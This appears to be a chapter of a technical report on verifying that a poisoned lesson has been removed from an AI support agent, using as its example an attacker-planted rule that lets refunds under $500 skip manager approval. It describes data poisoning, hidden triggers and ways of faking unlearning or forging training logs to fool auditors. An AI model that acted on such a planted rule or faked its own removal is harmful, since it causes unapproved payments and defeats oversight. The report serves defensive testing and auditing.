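By this point the operator in the refund case has a rebuilt store, a replayed session and a model that trained without the twelve bad logs. Each may still contain residue, and no single test would find all of it. The operator can work through these tests in order:

1. Search every store for copies of the bad item, including reworded ones.
2. Ask the agent about it directly, indirectly and repeatedly.
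3. Give the agent choices that the lesson would change, without mentioning the lesson.
4. Repeat the task that originally went wrong, using the repaired context, store and model together.
5. If the lesson reached the weights, also test paraphrases, possible triggers, further fine-tuning and membership inference, which means guessing from a model's predictions whether it trained on a given example.

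The operator should run the tests on a copy of the agent and discard the copy afterwards, because a question such as "Do refunds under $500 need approval?" contains part of the false rule, and an agent that saves its conversations could store it again. The operator should also switch off any filter that blocks answers about the rule, or the tests will measure the filter instead of the agent.

The search should cover summaries, skills, cached answers, training files and backups as well as the main store. An empty result is only weak evidence that the lesson is gone, because a skill can apply a rule without stating it. For example, a line of code that contacts a manager only for amounts above 500 would not match a search for "no approval needed".

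### Why every test needs a clean reference

An agent that was never exposed to the bad item can still fail some of these tests, because it may guess a deleted fact or skip an approval through an ordinary mistake. The operator therefore has to run each test on such an agent as a clean reference, and its failure rate is the test's false-positive rate. In the refund case, the day 26 model with a copy of the store from before the ticket is a good stand-in for that agent.

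Suppose the reference agent skips approval in 4% of 300 small refund requests and the repaired agent skips it in 5%. The standard error of the difference is about 1.7 percentage points, so the one-point difference is no evidence that the lesson remains. If the reference agent had never skipped approval, the repaired agent's 15 skipped approvals would be a clear warning.

Yao and colleagues also ran every test question on the reference and dropped any that produced a false alarm. They stopped using a language model to judge whether answers leaked the item because its false-positive rate was 34%.

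Even a low false-positive rate causes trouble when residue is rare. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, use this formula for the share of flagged records that a test flags correctly:

precision = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

Here π is the share of records that the test should flag, t is the share of those records that it does flag, and f is the false-positive rate. If a store holds 10,100 records and 100 of them contain traces of the false rule, a test that finds 90% of those 100 and wrongly flags 5% of the rest produces 90 correct flags and 500 wrong ones, a precision of about 15%. An operator who deleted every flagged record would lose 500 good records along with the 90 bad ones.

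### Asking in different ways

Yao and colleagues put six kinds of question to each agent after the attempted removal. They gave it a task that needed the item, asked for the item directly, told it to think aloud, asked what it had been told to forget, asked it to list what it knew, and gave it a sentence to complete. An episode counted as a leak if any of the six brought out the item. There were 30 episodes for each set of tasks:

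| Method | AgentDojo | LongMemEval | ToolSandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the agent to forget | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete the source text | 73% | 80% | 97% |
| Selective replay | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Clean reference | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Asking the agent what it had been told to forget was enough by itself to reveal the item in 87% to 100% of episodes, because the instruction to forget names the item.

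Repeating a question can reveal an item that a single attempt misses. *Leak@k* (2025) tested unlearned models on 400 questions about the material they were meant to forget. When a model always chose its most probable next word, 81% of the questions looked safe. With random sampling, the average leakage score for those questions rose from 0 to 0.107, where 1 means the answer leaked. The average over all 400 questions hardly changed, so it did not reflect the new leaks.

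If each answer to a question had a 10.7% chance of leaking, 20 attempts would bring out the fact with a probability of

1 − (1 − 0.107)²⁰ ≈ 90%

Real questions differ in how often they leak a fact, and some may never leak it. But an operator who asks each question only once could easily miss a fact that customers will see within a week.

The list should also include questions that the agent ought to answer, because an agent that refuses everything would pass a test that only checks for leaks. In the BEMULA tests by Xie and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash read the whole conversation, including the user's requests to forget certain facts. It failed 81 questions about other facts, and in 66 of these it answered that it didn't have the information. The refund agent should be able to state the real approval rule, explain how long a refund takes and learn a new limit if the company changes its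 policy.

### Watching what the agent does

To detect lessons that an agent acts on but never states, Yao and colleagues had agents choose between two nearly identical providers. The user had earlier ruled one of them out, then revoked that preference. There were 30 episodes, each with the providers listed in both orders. No agent ever stated the revoked preference, including those that had received no repair at all, but many still acted on it:

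| Method | Avoided the provider that the user had ruled out |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100% |
| Delete the memory record | 100% |
| Tell the agent to forget | 100% |
| Blank out the item's wording everywhere | 100% |
| Delete the source text | 80% |
| Selective replay | 32% |
| Clean reference | 32% |

The residue is the difference from the reference, so deleting the source text left 80 − 32 = 48 percentage points. An operator without a reference might have assumed that an unbiased agent would choose each provider half the time, and estimated the residue at only 30 points.

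The researchers then added the provider's name to the list of wording to remove. Blanking out the listed wording everywhere lowered the rate to 35%, close to the reference, but deleting the source text still left it at 80% because the agent's own summary remained. Redaction can work if the operator knows all the relevant words and removes them from every derived artifact. An operator can realistically do this for an account number, but not for a preference or a rule.

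For the refund agent, the operator can send pairs of requests that are identical except for the amount, such as $480 and $520. The real policy has no limit at $500, so an agent that has lost the false rule has no reason to treat the two differently. If the repaired agent asks a manager about $520 more often than about $480, it is probably still using the false rule. This comparison is more specific than counting skipped approvals, because most other mistakes would affect both amounts equally.

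### Repeating the original failure

The next test repeats the original task with all the repaired parts in place. It should include a fresh session that can rely only on the memory store, since an answer that is correct during the repair can be wrong again later.

Rebuilt summaries and skills also need their own checks before they return to use. In MemoRepair, the checks depend on the type of item. A recomputed item has to match a replay, and a multi-step procedure has to run correctly in an isolated test environment. A summary or skill that a model has rewritten needs the right format and must not break tasks that worked before. Zhao and colleagues measured how often stale results would pass:

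| Checks | Stale results that passed |
|---|---|
| Format only | 88.6% |
| Earlier tasks only | 29.8% |
| All checks | 0% |

The old refund skill would pass a format check, because the $500 rule is a valid instruction. It would also pass a task check that counts completed refunds, since every customer gets their money. The operator needs a test case in which the agent should wait for a manager instead of completing the refund. Zhao and colleagues warn that even an item that passes every check may be wrong in a situation the checks don't cover.

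### Additional tests for weights

Yoon and colleagues' position paper on the term "unlearning" lists changes that have brought supposedly forgotten content back. Some change only the question, by paraphrasing it, translating it or combining it with another. Others change the model, through a little more fine-tuning or through quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits to save memory. An operator who serves a quantized model should therefore test that version as well as the original.

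To test for relearning, the operator can fine-tune a copy of the repaired model on several nights of good logs and repeat the earlier tests. The clean reference needs the same extra training because ordinary updates change its behaviour too. Gulati and Wunder did this in their experiments.

If the agent may have learned a trigger from the bad examples, the operator should test for it by putting phrases from those examples into otherwise ordinary requests. In the refund case, the operator would copy the attacker's exact wording, the ticket's layout and any odd names or codes in it.

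A membership inference test can wrongly reject a model that was trained without the deleted examples. Researchers often treat a score of 0.5, which means the test can't distinguish deleted examples from ones that were never in the training data, as proof of forgetting. Gulati and Wunder retrained models of 1 and 1.5 billion parameters without the deleted examples, so the models should have scored about 0.5. On one benchmark, BookMIA, they scored 0.122 and 0.257, and the test would have rejected them.

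The problem was probably the choice of comparison texts. The deleted texts came from books that the models had probably read in their original training, while the comparison texts came from books they probably hadn't. When the researchers took the comparison texts from the same pool as the deleted ones, the score of 0.257 rose to 0.523. They ran this check on only one of the two models.

A score near 0.5 can also result from damage, since a broken model predicts everything badly. Gulati and Wunder therefore require a model to meet all of these conditions in the same run:

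- The membership score is between 0.45 and 0.55, on a comparison where the retrained model also scores about 0.5.
- The loss on the deleted examples has moved at least half as far as retraining would move it.
- The loss on the retained examples has moved by no more than 20% of that same distance.
- Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, has risen by no more than 10% on retained or new examples.

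They also retrain on all the original data with different random choices to measure how much the loss varies without any deletion. On the one benchmark and model where they could judge the methods fairly, none of the versions they tried of gradient ascent, NPO or a third method called SCRUB met all the conditions. The limits are judgements rather than statistical results, and another operator might reasonably choose different ones.

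### Looking inside the model

All the tests so far depend on outputs, which someone can change without changing what the model has learned. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, built two ways to fake removal in image classifiers. One retrains only the last layer, which turns the model's internal vectors into an answer. The other leaves the model unchanged but intercepts the deleted pictures when they are submitted and returns predictions like those the model typically makes for pictures it never saw. Tests based on outputs accepted these fake removals about 97% of the time.

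Their alternative compares the internal vectors of the old and new models on four measures, including how far each picture's vector has moved and whether the pictures nearest to it have changed. It then compares the deleted pictures with similar retained ones, so that a change affecting the whole model doesn't count. At least two measures must show a larger difference than random regrouping of the pictures would produce. The method judged 98.9% of cases correctly when the request covered a whole category and 94.9% when it covered individual pictures, and it rejected over 99% of the fakes.

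This is useful evidence that someone changed how a model processes the deleted data, but the change may not match what retraining would have produced. The method also needs access to the model's internal vectors, and it was tested only on images. An operator checking their own support agent can avoid the simplest deception by testing the agent without filters.

### What zero failures in n tests means

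Suppose that the repaired agent handles n independent test requests without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
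|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Yao and colleagues found zero leaks in 30 episodes of selective replay on each set of tasks, which by this measure is compatible with a true leak rate of up to 9.5%. The stronger evidence for replay is that, by design, the replayed agent never receives the item.

Whether a bound on the failure rate is good enough depends on how often the situation arises. If the support agent handles 200 small refunds a day, a failure rate of 1% would mean two unapproved refunds a day. The operator might therefore run 3,000 tests, or keep a person checking refunds until enough real cases have gone well.

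The bound applies only to requests like those in the test. Asking the same question 300 times shows how reliably the agent answers that question, not how it handles 300 different customers. The test requests should be a random sample of the agent's real work, or at least vary as real requests do.

Random sampling also offers almost no protection against a rare hidden trigger. Suppose an attacker's phrase always makes the agent skip approval but appears in only one in a million ordinary requests. A random sample of 300 has a 0.03% chance of including it. The conclusion that the agent fails on fewer than 1% of ordinary requests would be correct, but the attacker can use the phrase in every request they send. A tester would need about 3 million random requests for a 95% chance of including the phrase at least once.

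If the operator knows the phrase, 300 tests that all contain it give a useful bound on how often it still triggers the bad behavior. If the operator doesn't know the phrase, more random testing is a poor use of money. Retraining without the suspect examples gives better protection, as does a payment system that blocks each payment until a manager approves it.

### What an operator can certify

Tests can only sample an agent's behaviour. In some places the operator can also produce a record that someone else can check:

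| Place | What the operator can show | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Memory store | No record with a given ID exists in the store, its index or its backups | Reworded copies under other IDs |
| Context | The session matches a replay without the item | Whether people and tools would have responded in the same way |
| Weights | A logged training procedure ran without the listed examples | Bad examples missing from the list, and whether the log is honest |

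The record for the store is the easiest to check, but it covers the least. For a session, someone else can repeat the replay and compare the text word for word if they can reproduce the model's random choices. When Yao and colleagues let those choices vary, they found no detectable difference between the replayed agents and the clean reference on four measures of behaviour. The same tests did detect a difference when the researchers had only blanked out the item's wording, so the tests were sensitive enough to find some residue. The researchers note that failing to detect a difference doesn't prove there is none.

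### Can anyone prove that a model never used certain data?

A dishonest company could falsely claim to have removed a lesson from an agent's weights. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that the weights alone can't show whether the lesson was removed, because different datasets can produce the same weights.

Their argument starts from the fact that each training step averages the gradients of the examples in a batch, so two batches with the same average change the weights in the same way. In a toy model with one weight, a batch with gradients of 3 and 5 has the same average, 4, as a batch with gradients of 2 and 6. If the first batch contains the data to delete and the second doesn't, the resulting model could have come from either batch.

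A training log doesn't solve the problem by itself. Suppose that the log lists the weights w_i before each step and the batch x_i used in it. An auditor repeats each step with the training rule g and accepts it if

‖w_{i+1} − g(w_i, x_i)‖ ≤ ε

The auditor has to allow a small error ε because different computers round numbers differently. The company can then look for a batch that excludes the deleted data but leads to nearly the same weights, and write that batch into the log instead. The log now describes training without the data, although the company hasn't changed the model.

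Thudi and colleagues tried this on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They drew many random batches without the deleted example and kept the one that came closest. With batches of 1,000 images, the error was about one millionth. They also proved that such forgery is more likely to succeed with larger batches. They conclude that unlearning can be defined only by the procedure used, so a company has to show an outside auditor that it carried out a suitable procedure.

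Later work suggests that forgery is harder than this. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured the rounding errors from honestly repeating a training step. The errors from forged batches were often several orders of magnitude larger, so an auditor who sets ε at the level of normal rounding would catch current forgeries. The paper also describes an argument by Baluta and colleagues that an auditor with the original hardware and software should accept no error, a standard existing forgeries can't meet.

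Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, calculated how rare suitable replacement data is. Under certain assumptions, the volume of data points whose gradient is within ε of the original shrinks at least as fast as

ε^((d−r)/2)

where d is the number of dimensions of the data and r is the number of directions in which a change to the data barely affects the gradient. If d − r is 100, making ε ten times smaller shrinks this bound by a factor of 10⁵⁰. A forger would therefore need very unusual data, which an auditor might notice. This doesn't rule out a clever search, and a calculation about continuous volumes fits images better than text.

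These replies make a false log easier to detect, but an auditor still can't judge from the final weights alone and needs the log, the checkpoints and the data. *zkUnlearner* (2025) tries to reduce that need with zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the data. Thudi and colleagues had already recommended verifiable computation of this kind, but they warned that a company could correctly carry out the calculation on a forged batch, so an auditor would also need to know where the data came from.

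Forged proof is less of a risk for an operator checking their own agent, since they have no reason to deceive themselves. The larger risk is that their list of bad examples is incomplete, which even a valid proof would not reveal.

### Evidence that the provider builds in

Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, propose that unlearning should leave evidence for the person who asked for it. For each answer, the company calculates how much less probable it has become, averaged over its n tokens:

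G = (1/n) Σ (log p_old − log p_new)

They call a removal auditable if this gap clearly separates the deleted data from the retained data. None of the eleven unlearning methods they tested was auditable while also forgetting well, keeping other knowledge and hiding from outsiders which data the company had deleted. Hiding the deleted data conflicts with auditability, because a difference that helps the company prove a deletion can also help an attacker discover it.

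Their solution has two stages. The first trains the new model until G is at least 6 on the deleted data, which makes each token about 400 times less probable on average, and keeps G near zero on the retained data. The second hides the difference from users by drafting each answer with the original model, rejecting the draft if its gap is too large, and trying again with the rejected words blocked.

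On TOFU, one of the benchmarks, this raised nearly all the scores for separation and hiding to almost 1. But the system still uses the original model to write its answers, so the deleted information is still in the model and only filtered from the output, which this report calls suppression. The gap is also weak proof because the company that calculates it has trained the model to produce it. A large gap shows that the new model treats the deleted data differently, not that it behaves like a model that never saw the data.

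### What a removal report should state

Yoon and colleagues recommend that anyone who claims to have unlearned something should name the guarantee and the reference model. For an agent, a useful report would state:

- what the bad item was, where it entered and when
- which derived artifacts the trace found, and which parts of the system don't record their sources
- what the operator did in each place, in exact terms such as "erased", "quarantined", "replayed", "unlearned" or "suppressed"
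- which clean reference the operator used, and how it differs from an agent that never met the item
- how many times each test ran, how often the repaired agent and the reference failed, and the upper bound if there were no failures
- which copies remain in backups, old checkpoints or other models, and when the operator will delete them
- which payments, messages or other outside effects the removal did not reverse
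- what nobody tested, and when the tests will run again

For the refund case, the central part might read: "The company reran the fine-tuning for days 27 to 30 without twelve known bad logs. In 300 varied requests for refunds under $500, neither the repaired agent nor the day 26 reference skipped approval, so the repaired agent's failure rate on similar requests is probably below 1%. The tests included the attacker's wording but can't rule out an unknown trigger. The company will repeat the tests after each of the next seven nights of training, and the payment system will require a manager's approval throughout."
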